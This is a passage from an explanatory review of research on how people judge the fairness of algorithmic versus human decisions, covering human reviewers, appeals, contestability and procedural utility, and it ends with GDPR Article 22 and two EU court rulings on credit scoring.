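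*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) examined how much human involvement people want. Each of 1,598 American participants read about one of four degrees of involvement in three settings: police predicting where in a city violent crimes will happen, a school board choosing applicants who are likely to graduate, and an immigration officer placing refugees where they are likely to find work. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7.

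| Who decides | What the human does | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Analyses every case without a computer | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human with machine advice, high involvement | Analyses every case and also sees the computer's assessment | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human with machine advice, low involvement | Usually relies on the computer and analyses only some cases | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
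| Machine alone | Nothing, and cannot overrule the computer | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Machine advice with high human involvement scored highest in every setting, though in school admissions its lead over a human alone could be due to chance. On average, it scored 0.31 points (about 0.2 standard deviations) higher than a human alone and 0.56 points (about 0.36 standard deviations) higher than a machine alone.

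Participants expected this procedure to be the most accurate, apparently because they thought two assessments were better than one, and this explained a considerable part of its advantage over a human alone. Expected accuracy did not explain why the machine alone scored worst, because participants expected a machine to be about as accurate as a human. In the bail experiment by Chen and colleagues, doubts about accuracy explained nearly 30 per cent of the fairness gap. Everyone in that experiment read that John had lost, which may have made them wonder whether the algorithm was wrong, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not reveal the result of any case.

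Low involvement scored about the same as a human alone on average, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach infer that people are fairly open to leaving most of the work to a machine. But reactions varied by setting. In school admissions, low involvement scored 0.29 points below a human alone. In policing it scored 0.23 points above, which could be chance. A human police officer scored no better than a machine, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. People who distrust officials may be less bothered when those officials leave most of the work to a machine.

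Participants were about as willing to have a procedure used on themselves as on the public. In the medical experiment by Longoni and colleagues, by contrast, resistance to AI disappeared when the care was for someone else.

High involvement saves no work, because the official still analyses every case. An agency that automates to save money would prefer low involvement.

### Letting users adjust the algorithm

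In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a much smaller role for humans. Participants forecasting students' test scores were far more willing to use a statistical model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve a forecast noticeably. They seemed to want some control without caring how much.

These participants used the algorithm themselves, and the students whose scores they forecast did not take part in the experiment. Newman and colleagues asked outside observers to judge a similar arrangement for setting bonuses, and found that it made little difference to perceived fairness. Being able to adjust a bonus gives some control to the manager but not to the employee who receives it. Letting recruiters adjust an algorithm's scores could therefore make them more willing to use it without making applicants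 any happier.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, also studied users. Their experiment had 292 participants, about half of them students at a technical university in Zurich. Participants predicted how well American school students had done in a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could get each prediction from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average.

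Participants who could change the model's prediction before submitting it chose the model 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who had to submit it unchanged. They were also more confident in what they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

### Does the human improve the decision?

In the Zurich experiment, the participants' changes made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile points when they could not change the predictions and 18.0 when they could. They changed 63 per cent of the predictions, but were less likely to change the worst ones, those at least 26 points off, than the others (60 per cent against 64). When they did change the worst ones, they changed them by less (9.6 points against 11.3).

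People would behave like this if they could not tell which predictions were wrong. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so if those facts were misleading, both would get the prediction wrong. An official who can phone the applicant or read a document that was not entered into the system has a better chance of finding a mistake. Sele and Chugunova warn that reviewers may more often use less information than the system, because a sophisticated system can process more than a person can take in.

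The loss of accuracy was small, and experts might do better than students. Most participants thought a human should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average answer was 75. Either they did not realise that human changes could make predictions worse, or they thought oversight was worth the loss.

A reviewer can catch many mistakes and still lower accuracy. Suppose a system rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them by mistake. A reviewer examines every rejection and reverses 40 per cent of the mistaken ones but also 5 per cent of the correct ones. She corrects 40 mistakes and makes 45 new ones. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

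c × m > h × (1 − m)

In this condition, m is the share of the reviewed rejections that are mistaken, c is the share of mistaken rejections that the reviewer reverses, and h is the share of correct rejections that she reverses. With these values of c and h, her review reduces mistakes only if more than 11 per cent of the rejections are mistaken. As a system improves, m falls, so a reviewer who once reduced mistakes can begin to increase them. The condition counts all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly rejecting someone is worse than wrongly accepting someone, review can be worthwhile at a lower m.

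### Reviewers who follow the machine

A reviewer can also fail by changing too little. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds. An agency could reduce this problem by having officials record their own view before seeing the system's advice, though the officials would then have to analyse every case. In hiring, recruiters followed biased AI recommendations 90 per cent of the time, according to *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026).

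Other reviewers follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched stereotypes about a group. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because the experiment came soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm.

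BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers rated staff with the help of an algorithm's recommendations. When managers could choose whether to follow them, their wish to protect relationships at work brought back the bias that the algorithm should have removed. Letting users overrule an algorithm makes them more willing to work with it, but also lets their own preferences back into the decision.

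*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. He argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security about faulty systems. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

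### The nominal reviewer

A nominal reviewer formally has the final say but rarely examines a case. Green warns that people will accept decisions because of such a reviewer without getting any protection from mistakes. The low-involvement results suggest that this can happen. Participants knew that the official usually relied on the computer, but on average they rated the procedure about as fair as a human deciding alone and slightly fairer than a machine deciding alone.

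Some employers let a program screen job applicants before a person chooses among those who pass. The program rejects the others without any human considering them. Yet the American job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* strongly preferred this arrangement to one in which AI decided alone. They may have pictured themselves among the applicants who pass.

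A nominal reviewer doesn't always make people more accepting, though. In Yalcin and colleagues' experiments, an employee who passively oversaw the algorithm did little to improve customers' reactions. Wang, Harper and Zhu found no detectable difference in perceived fairness when workers read that staff would consider each case after the algorithm. The wording may matter, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach specified that the official had discretion and the final say, while "oversight" is vague.

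An agency could help people judge its reviewers by putting deliberate mistakes in some files and counting how many the reviewers find. This would be a better test than publishing how often reviewers change the system's decisions, since a low figure could mean either that the system is good or that the reviewers do not check the decisions. Anyone who has to decide whether human involvement is more than a formality faces the same difficulty, including courts applying data protection law.

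### The parts of contestability

Contestability is how much a system lets people challenge its decisions and get them changed. It has at least five parts, and a failure in any one can make the others useless.

| Part | What the decision subject needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that a machine decided and that she can challenge the decision | The letter mentions neither |
| Grounds | A kind of objection that the reviewer will consider | She can dispute the facts but not the rule |
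| Reviewer | Someone able and willing to judge the case afresh | The system that made the mistake assesses the same data again |
| Speed | An answer while it still matters | The employer has already filled the job |
| Power | A reviewer who can change the result | The reviewer can only confirm that the system followed its rule |

Organisations often leave the grounds for contesting an automated decision unclear. In Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) ask whether people should be able to contest the data, or even the use of an algorithm at all. If the system did what its programmers intended, it is unclear what people could contest. They add that many AI guidelines mention a right to challenge decisions but give little guidance on how to do so. Researchers who study how people interact with computers tend to see contesting as a more interactive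 process than a review after the decision. The American Arbitration Association's system works a little like this, since the parties can correct its summary of their case before it drafts an award.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) asked 58 people what they would contest after an algorithm refused a home loan. Of these, 28 mentioned the factors it used or the weight it gave them, and 10 mentioned the use of AI. An individual appeal does not suit either objection well. A bank can correct one borrower's income figure without changing anyone else's application, but if it accepts that income should count for more, it has a reason to reconsider every borrower it has refused.

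People also need to know why a decision went against them before they can contest it. The same 58 people chose which of five kinds of explanation would best help someone contest the refusal. They most often chose one that combined how much each fact had counted with what would have changed the result (a counterfactual). A counterfactual alone was less popular, perhaps because a borrower can learn from it what to do differently next time but not what the bank might have got wrong.

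### What people want from an appeal

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues studied which kind of review people would want after an algorithm refused them a loan. The options included a review that considers new information from the applicant and one that makes a completely new decision using the original information. According to the summary in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, the type of review and its speed mattered more than who the reviewer was.

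This ranking depends on the options in the experiment. Speed counts for more when a review might take months than when the slowest review takes two days. People still generally prefer a human reviewer.

*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people prefer human review because they want control over the process to improve their chances, and they see a human reviewer as easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. One of Claudy and colleagues' participants gave a similar reason for choosing a human manager, saying that a machine would ignore their charm. Some of the demand for human review may therefore be a hope for leniency, which would be unfair to less persuasive applicants.

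After their preliminary survey, Yurrita and colleagues tested explanations, oversight and appeals together. They told 267 participants about Kim, whose application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday had failed. The descriptions varied at random in three other respects:

- Kim got either no explanation or one that gave the weight of each factor and what would have changed the result.
- Either the algorithm worked alone, or a bank employee checked its decision when the algorithm's confidence was low.
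- Kim could not appeal, could object and add information for the same system to reassess, or could ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and the possibility of an appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that either kind of fairness depended on the employee's checks or on the purpose of the loan. People who rated informational and procedural fairness higher also found the process fairer overall.

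An appeal did not fully satisfy participants. Even when Kim had one, they could still give low ratings to her ability to express her views and influence the result. Human oversight may even have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. No appeal procedure can fully meet all the demands in participants' comments. They wanted attention to personal circumstances but also a standard, fact-based process, and they wanted human involvement but also a quick answer.

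Yurrita and colleagues report that none of several appeal designs tested in an earlier study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues improved perceived fairness. In a study of job applicants by Zhou and colleagues (2026), people reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed their rejection by AI. But according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, this does not show that the manager's review was more accurate or fairer. An employer that cares mainly about its reputation could therefore benefit from the review even if the manager never changed a decision.

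### Why the findings differ

Yurrita and colleagues found no benefit from human oversight, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that high human involvement scored best. This may partly be because the humans did different amounts of work. In the first study, a bank employee looked only at cases in which the algorithm lacked confidence, so participants could not assume that anyone had read the application from Kim, the applicant. In the second, the American official with high involvement analysed every case.

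Sample size could also explain the difference. Yurrita and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. In the American experiment, the difference from a machine alone was 0.36 standard deviations for high human involvement and only about 0.13 for low involvement. Yurrita and colleagues' sample could easily have been too small to detect benefits of that size.

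The two teams also measured fairness differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked one question about how fair the procedure was. Yurrita and colleagues averaged the answers to seven questions, including some about consistency and bias. If human involvement makes a process seem more attentive but less consistent, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

The studies appear to conflict over reviewers because they made different comparisons. In the study by Lyons and colleagues, everyone had a review and people compared different kinds, so it makes sense that they cared about what the review involved and how long it took. Yurrita and colleagues compared having an appeal with having none. In the 2026 experiment with job seekers, human involvement mattered more than an appeal, but it mostly meant a human making the original decision, which affects every applicant who reaches that stage.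 The three results are compatible, since the same person might want a human to decide, but want a quick appeal if a machine does.

The studies also differ in what participants had at stake. Users in Zurich accepted a model's help with predictions about strangers and could earn more if the model was right. Kim was fictional, so participants lost nothing when the bank refused the loan. Only the applicants in Zhou and colleagues' study were judging an organisation that had rejected them. Their reactions are probably the best guide to how reviews affect people after bad news, but they were opinions of an employer, not fairness ratings or decisions to accept the result.

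### Do appeals correct mistakes?

Appeals are more likely than routine checks to meet the condition for useful review. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 rejected applicants appeal, and 40 of these were rejected by mistake. The reviewer still reverses 40 per cent of mistaken rejections and 5 per cent of correct ones, so she corrects 16 mistakes and makes 3 new ones. When she checked every rejection, she made more mistakes than she corrected. She also has only a tenth as many files to read, and the applicants may give her information that the system did not have.

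This works only if people who were wrongly rejected are more likely to appeal than people who were correctly rejected. That is plausible when the mistake is about a fact, because applicants know their own debts and qualifications, but less plausible when the rule itself is faulty. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, nearly everyone challenged the rejection based on a false debt record, but far fewer challenged the one in which the algorithm had ignored a high income.

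Appeals also leave out people who notice a mistake but lack the time or confidence to challenge it. If these people are mostly poor or busy, even a good appeal procedure could make a system less equal than having none, because the reviewer would correct mistakes only for applicants better placed to complain. Nobody appeals against a loan or job they should not have got, so an organisation can learn about its wrongful rejections from appeals, but not about its wrongful approvals.

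An organisation could combine the two methods by having reviewers examine all appeals and a random sample of the remaining decisions. The sample would let it estimate how many mistaken rejections people never challenge. If that number were high, a low appeal rate would be a sign that the procedure was failing, though the organisation might have taken it as evidence that people accepted its decisions.

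## Does automation take away something people value apart from the outcome?

A bank that cared only about accuracy would drop a human reviewer who added more mistakes to its loan decisions than she corrected. Some borrowers might still want to keep her. If they would want this even after accepting that she made the decisions worse, they value having a person decide for its own sake. Frey and colleagues would count this as procedural utility if it affects the borrowers' well-being.

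A preference for human decisions is not enough to prove this, because it has two possible parts:

preference for a human = (expected result with a human − expected result with a machine) + (v(human) − v(machine))

As before, v is the value of the procedure itself, so only the second bracket is procedural utility. Most experiments on the fairness gap cannot separate the two brackets, because participants have their own doubts about accuracy, as they did in the bail experiment by Chen and colleagues.

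Researchers can separate the value people place on a procedure from the value they place on its outcomes by varying procedure and performance independently. For example, each participant could judge either a recruiter or a program that wrongly rejects either 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. Comparing the recruiter with the program at the same error rate shows how much people value the procedure itself, as long as they believe the figures. This design can also test whether people value a procedure more when there are more mistakes to correct.

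An older method was to set up a procedure so that it could not change the result. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites the classic example, Lind, Kanfer and Earley's *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), in which people gave higher fairness ratings when they could voice their opinions, even if it was too late to change the decision. Thibaut and Walker's explanation, that voice gives people influence over the result, cannot fully account for this unless people hope to influence the next decision.

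### Equal performance, different decision-makers

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran a conjoint experiment with 9,030 American adults in 2022. About a third of them chose ten times between a human and an algorithm to decide who stays in jail before trial or who gets a bank loan. For each option, they saw the rate of crimes or unpaid loans and the shares of low-risk white and minority people wrongly jailed or refused. The researchers drew these figures at random from the same ranges for both, so the humans and the algorithms performed equally well on average.

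Participants chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for bail and 4.3 points more often for loans. In the bail scenario, most people would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if the crime rate under the algorithm was at least 8 points lower. Removing even the largest possible racial difference in wrongful detention would not have led most people to choose the algorithm.

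Even with the figures, participants relied partly on their own beliefs and rated the humans' performance higher, although it was no better. After choosing, they also said which decision-maker they thought was fairer and which was better at keeping crime or defaults low in the real world. The table shows how often they chose the human. The middle row is an approximation calculated from the other rows, not a published figure.

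| Belief about the real world | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are fairer and more effective | 63% | 59% |
| Humans are better at one and algorithms at the other | about 53% | about 53% |
| Algorithms are fairer and more effective | 44% | 46% |

Bansak and Paulson conclude that the average preference for humans comes mainly from people who believe that humans perform better. Beliefs do explain most of the difference between the groups, but people with mixed beliefs also leaned slightly towards the human. In addition, people who thought humans perform better favoured humans more strongly than people who thought algorithms perform better favoured algorithms. This pattern would arise if most people had a small preference for humans in addition to their beliefs about performance. It is weak evidence for such a preference, because people may have adjusted their stated beliefs to match the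 choices they had just made.

The preference also varied by political party. In the bail scenario, Republicans chose the human over the algorithm by 12.7 percentage points, and Democrats by 4.5 points.

The policing experiment *Artificial fairness?* varied who made a decision and whether it turned out well. Its participants, about 640 people, trusted decisions more on average when a human made them, and also when they succeeded. For decisions about an area, they trusted the human more than the algorithm by 0.60 points after both success and failure, on a scale where ratings typically varied by about 0.8. For decisions about an individual, they trusted the two almost equally. Good results therefore did not remove the human's advantage in decisions about an area, though one success may not have changed what participants expected of the algorithm in future.

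### What job seekers would choose

These participants were judging decisions about other people. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, by Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt (2026), asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight such choices. The systems varied at random in six respects:

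- AI decided alone, AI screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or AI made suggestions to a human who decided.
- The system wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.
- Applicants got a meaningful explanation or none.
- They could or could not ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out).
- They could or could not have a human re-examine a rejection (an appeal).
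- An independent auditor did or did not check the system for bias.

Having a human make the final decision raised the chance that people would choose a system by 27.2 percentage points, averaged over the two arrangements that included one. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 28.5 points, and the difference between these two effects could be chance. The other features mattered less:

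| Feature | Effect on the chance of choosing a system, in points | Change in this effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10 to 30 per cent | Plausible range of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |

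Job seekers favoured human decision-makers much more strongly than the observers in Bansak and Paulson's experiment did, perhaps because the job seekers imagined being judged themselves. Another possible reason is that the human decision-makers in the hiring experiment always had help from AI, the combination that also scored highest in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment.

### Do people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes?

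The last two columns of the table test two accounts of why procedures matter. On the error-correction account, people want an appeal because it might reverse a mistake. On the intrinsic-value account, they want it at least partly for itself, for example because it shows that the employer respects them. The two can be combined in a formula:

value of an appeal = s + k × e

Here e is the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, k is the value of the chance to reverse those mistakes, and s is any value the appeal has apart from that. If people care only about correcting mistakes, s is zero, and an appeal should be three times as valuable when e is 30 per cent as when it is 10 per cent.

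At the lowest error rate, the option to appeal made people 15.0 percentage points more likely to choose a system. This effect hardly changed as the error rate rose, although it should have grown towards 45 points at the highest rate if people valued appeals only for correcting errors.

A small study would often miss a real change, so failing to detect one does not prove that there was none. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. A feature passed only if the whole plausible range of the change (a 90 per cent confidence interval) lay within that limit. The appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the audit all passed. With a stricter limit of 3 points, the appeal and the opt-out still passed, but the explanation and the audit narrowly failed.

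The top of the range for the appeal is a rise of 2.2 points. If the formula is right, correcting mistakes could account for only about 1 of the 15 points that an appeal was worth at the lowest error rate.

Human involvement failed the test because its range goes below −5. Its effect was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. The drop at 30 per cent is the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts, but it doesn't show that people want humans less when systems fail more. It appeared only at the highest error rate, and chance could explain it when the researchers analysed odds instead of percentage points.

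### Other reasons for the result

The experiment counts against the simplest form of the error-correction account, but not against every explanation based on results. An appeal gives everyone who was rejected a second chance, including people the system was right to reject. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are qualified and the system rejects the other 80. If it also rejects 10 per cent of the qualified applicants, it rejects 82 people in total. If it rejects 30 per cent of them, the total is 86. An applicant unsure whether she is qualified would value the second chance almost equally in both cases, only because she wants the job.

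Two other results suggest that job seekers may also have counted good features without working out how they combine. They valued the chance to request a human evaluation just as much when a human already made the decision, although it should have been worth less then. They also slightly preferred AI that made suggestions to AI that screened applicants first, and this preference did not grow with the error rate. A human sees the applications that AI would reject only when AI makes suggestions, so people thinking about how to correct mistakes should have cared more about this difference as mistakes became more common. If people were simply counting features, the steady value they placed on an appeal is little evidence of why they want one.

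Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also suggest that people may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, which would offset the greater need for appeals. Another possibility they raise is that people may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate implies.

The choices were hypothetical, and nobody could reject both systems. The descriptions left out how long an appeal would take, how much effort it would involve and how often it would succeed. Real applicants might value an appeal less after waiting a month for the answer.

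### When people choose the algorithm

People sometimes choose an algorithm over a human, as the applicants who preferred an AI interviewer showed. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found a similar preference when an algorithm made the final decision and real money was at stake. The online experiment had 212 participants, nearly all students from Hamburg. Most of them earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (solving a puzzle). The researchers then paired participants and asked each one whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings.

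The human option was a stranger who had no stake in the result and was told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people said how they would divide such earnings. If 76 per cent of them would have left a division unchanged, the algorithm left it unchanged with a probability of 76 per cent.

Participants chose the algorithm over a human about 64 per cent of the time, and fear of bias did not explain this. Everyone had first picked a favourite from two paintings, and in one version of the experiment the human would know which participants shared his or her taste. This did not change how often people chose the algorithm, though it lowered their later ratings of fairness and satisfaction by about a third of a point on seven-point scales.

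After seeing how the earnings had been divided, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction. This comparison held constant the division and whether it followed a consistent principle. Consistency mattered much more than who decided, as dividing the earnings without a consistent principle lowered perceived fairness by 1.4 points. The algorithm did this in 13 per cent of its decisions, compared with 3 per cent for humans. Participants were no more satisfied when they got the decision-maker they had chosen.

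The small advantage for humans is also uncertain. When Chugunova and Luhan added 134 people who had no choice of decision-maker, the difference in perceived fairness fell to 0.12 points, which could be chance. The difference in satisfaction fell to 0.17 points, which was borderline statistically significant. In the abstract of an earlier version, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) report that participants saw the two kinds of decision as equally fair.

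The human decision-maker in this experiment offered little of what people might miss in an automated decision, such as individual attention. This person was anonymous, never talked with the participants and knew only their earnings and perhaps which painting they liked. Participants also chose between one stranger's idea of fairness and an algorithm that reflected hundreds of people's ideas, so some may have wanted the majority view more than they wanted a machine. Job applicants who choose a human probably expect someone different, such as an experienced recruiter who reads their applications.

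### Choice, satisfaction and well-being

Most of the Hamburg students chose the algorithm, but people were then slightly more satisfied, on average, with the human decisions. The students may have wrongly predicted what they would like, or they may have chosen the algorithm for reasons other than satisfaction, such as believing it was the right way to decide. Either way, their choices are a poor measure of procedural utility.

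People can also go along with a process they object to. On a five-point scale, the American job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on average, but the employers' right to decide this way at 2.85. About 8 per cent doubted that employers had this right but still intended to apply.

*Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?* (Benz and Stutzer, 2003) used a 1998 survey of 22,622 British employees to study satisfaction with pay. Among people with similar wages, jobs, hours and qualifications, those whose managers frequently asked for their views on pay were more satisfied with it, so differences in pay could not explain the result. On average, employees who were frequently asked were 8.4 percentage points more likely to be one point more satisfied, compared with 5.5 percentage points for those earning about £3.40 more an hour.

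Part of this effect came from good workplaces in general, since managers who ask about pay may treat staff well in other ways. Accounting for general relations with managers removed about a third of the effect, and accounting for consultation on other subjects removed about another third. The rest was still too large to be chance. But the effect was on satisfaction with pay, and someone can be pleased with how a company sets pay without being happier overall.

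Frey and Stutzer measured satisfaction with life, using interviews from 1992 to 1994 in which more than 6,000 people in Switzerland rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws or force a vote on public spending. People might be happier in cantons with stronger rights because these cantons have better policies. To separate this effect from the value of taking part itself, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote.

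Citizens were more satisfied than foreigners by 0.55 points in cantons with weak rights and by 0.80 points in cantons with strong ones. If foreigners benefit from good policies as much as citizens do, the difference between these figures is the procedural utility of stronger rights:

0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 points

After accounting for income, health, age, language and other characteristics, they estimated that about two thirds of the benefit citizens got from stronger rights was procedural. Moving from the canton with the weakest rights to the one with the strongest would make a citizen 9.1 percentage points more likely to be completely satisfied with life, even without any effect on policy. Moving from the lowest income group to the highest would add 6.5 points. The estimates for rights would be too high if cantons with strong rights also had policies that favoured citizens over foreigners.

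Frey and Stutzer found no reliable link between life satisfaction and turnout, so the benefit seemed to come from having the rights rather than using them. People might similarly value being able to opt out of automated decisions, even if they never do. If so, an employer who judged the opt-out by how few applicants asked for a human would underestimate its value.

The experiments by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, Bansak and Paulson, and Chugunova and Luhan have no comparable measure of well-being. The survey of older employees that links algorithmic evaluation to lower job satisfaction comes closer, but working for a cold employer could also explain the link. To do for automation what Frey and Stutzer did for voting, researchers would need to compare people who get the same results through different procedures. A benefits agency could randomly assign claims to officials or a program, have both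 apply the same rule, and later ask claimants how satisfied they are with their lives. One decision would probably have too small an effect to detect without a very large sample, so it might be easier to study workers whom an algorithm manages every day.

The case for procedural utility is therefore incomplete. People care who decides and whether they can appeal, and these preferences do not depend only on the error rate. Part of the preference for humans is probably a wish for a human decision in itself, because people leaned towards humans even when the stated performance was equal and their beliefs about who does better were mixed. But hopes of leniency or a second chance could also explain part of it, and the best estimate of the effect on satisfaction is small and uncertain. It is too early to say whether automation makes people's lives worse apart from its results.

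### Getting used to automated decisions

Most of the American job seekers had already been evaluated by AI, and Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that they preferred human involvement almost as strongly as the rest. Human involvement raised the chance of choosing a system by 26.9 percentage points among those with this experience and 28.2 points among those without it, a difference that could be chance. This is some evidence against the idea that any loss will fade as automated decisions become normal and people stop expecting a personal reply from an employer.

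This is only a rough test of habituation, because researchers did not assign the experience at random, and a few rejections by AI might make one person indifferent and another resentful. Following the same people for several years would test it better. The Swiss results suggest that procedural utility can last, since citizens with stronger voting rights were more satisfied even though most citizens had presumably lived with their cantons' rules for a long time.

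### When automation improves the procedure

So far, v(human) has seemed likely to be larger than v(machine), but it can also be smaller. Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment by Bai and colleagues in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where either a manager or a computer terminal gave workers lists of items to collect from the shelves. Those who got their lists from the computer thought the assignment fairer and picked items almost 20 per cent more efficiently. Workers may have suspected managers of giving the easy lists to favourites. Assigning lists also doesn't require judging a worker's character or ability, so the workers had less reason to want personal attention than someone being considered for promotion.

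Automation can also make it affordable to offer procedures that people would otherwise go without, such as the hearing before an algorithm in the bail experiment. Procedural utility therefore depends on all the features of a procedure together. Applicants might be better off, for example, with a program that lets them correct its summary of their case than with an official who never meets them.

Employers could do something similar with pay. Only about 6 per cent of the British employees said managers frequently asked for their views on it. Software could ask everyone each month at almost no cost. But the employees were describing conversations with managers, and they may have valued being asked because someone with power over their pay had to listen to the answer.

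## What does the law guarantee to a person judged by a machine?

Nothing obliges most employers to ask for their workers' views on pay, but a law can oblige an employer to listen to someone whom its software has rejected. Laws on automated decisions give people several different things:

| What the law gives | Main examples | What a rejected job applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from a decision by machine alone | GDPR, Article 22(1) | Complain that no person considered her application |
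| Human review after the decision | GDPR, Article 22(3); UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Ask a person to look at the rejection again |
| An explanation | GDPR, Article 15; EU AI Act, Article 86 | Ask how the program contributed to the rejection |
| A duty on the organisation to supervise or audit the system | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; New York City's Local Law 144 | Very little, except report a breach |

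### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machine alone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour. Article 22 also covers companies and public agencies. It applies when three conditions hold:

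1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has a legal effect, such as ending a contract or refusing a benefit, or a similarly significant effect.

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

Although the article is worded as a right, European data protection authorities read it as a prohibition. On that reading, organisations must comply even if nobody objects, so the protection does not depend on people knowing about it. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

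Despite the prohibition, an organisation may decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore guarantees many people only a review after the decision, if they ask for one. Consent is a doubtful basis for automated hiring, since the GDPR requires it to be freely given and an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse.

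### Two rulings on credit scores

A lender often buys a credit score from another company and then decides whether to lend. In the SCHUFA case, a rejected loan applicant asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender makes the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the credit agency knows but makes no decision. A refusal can therefore still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee signs it.

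In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

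A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the competent authority or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to know. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

The right to this information is certain only for decisions covered by Article 22. If a recruiter genuinely makes the final decision with a program's help, the employer may not have to explain the program.

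### The fine on Uber

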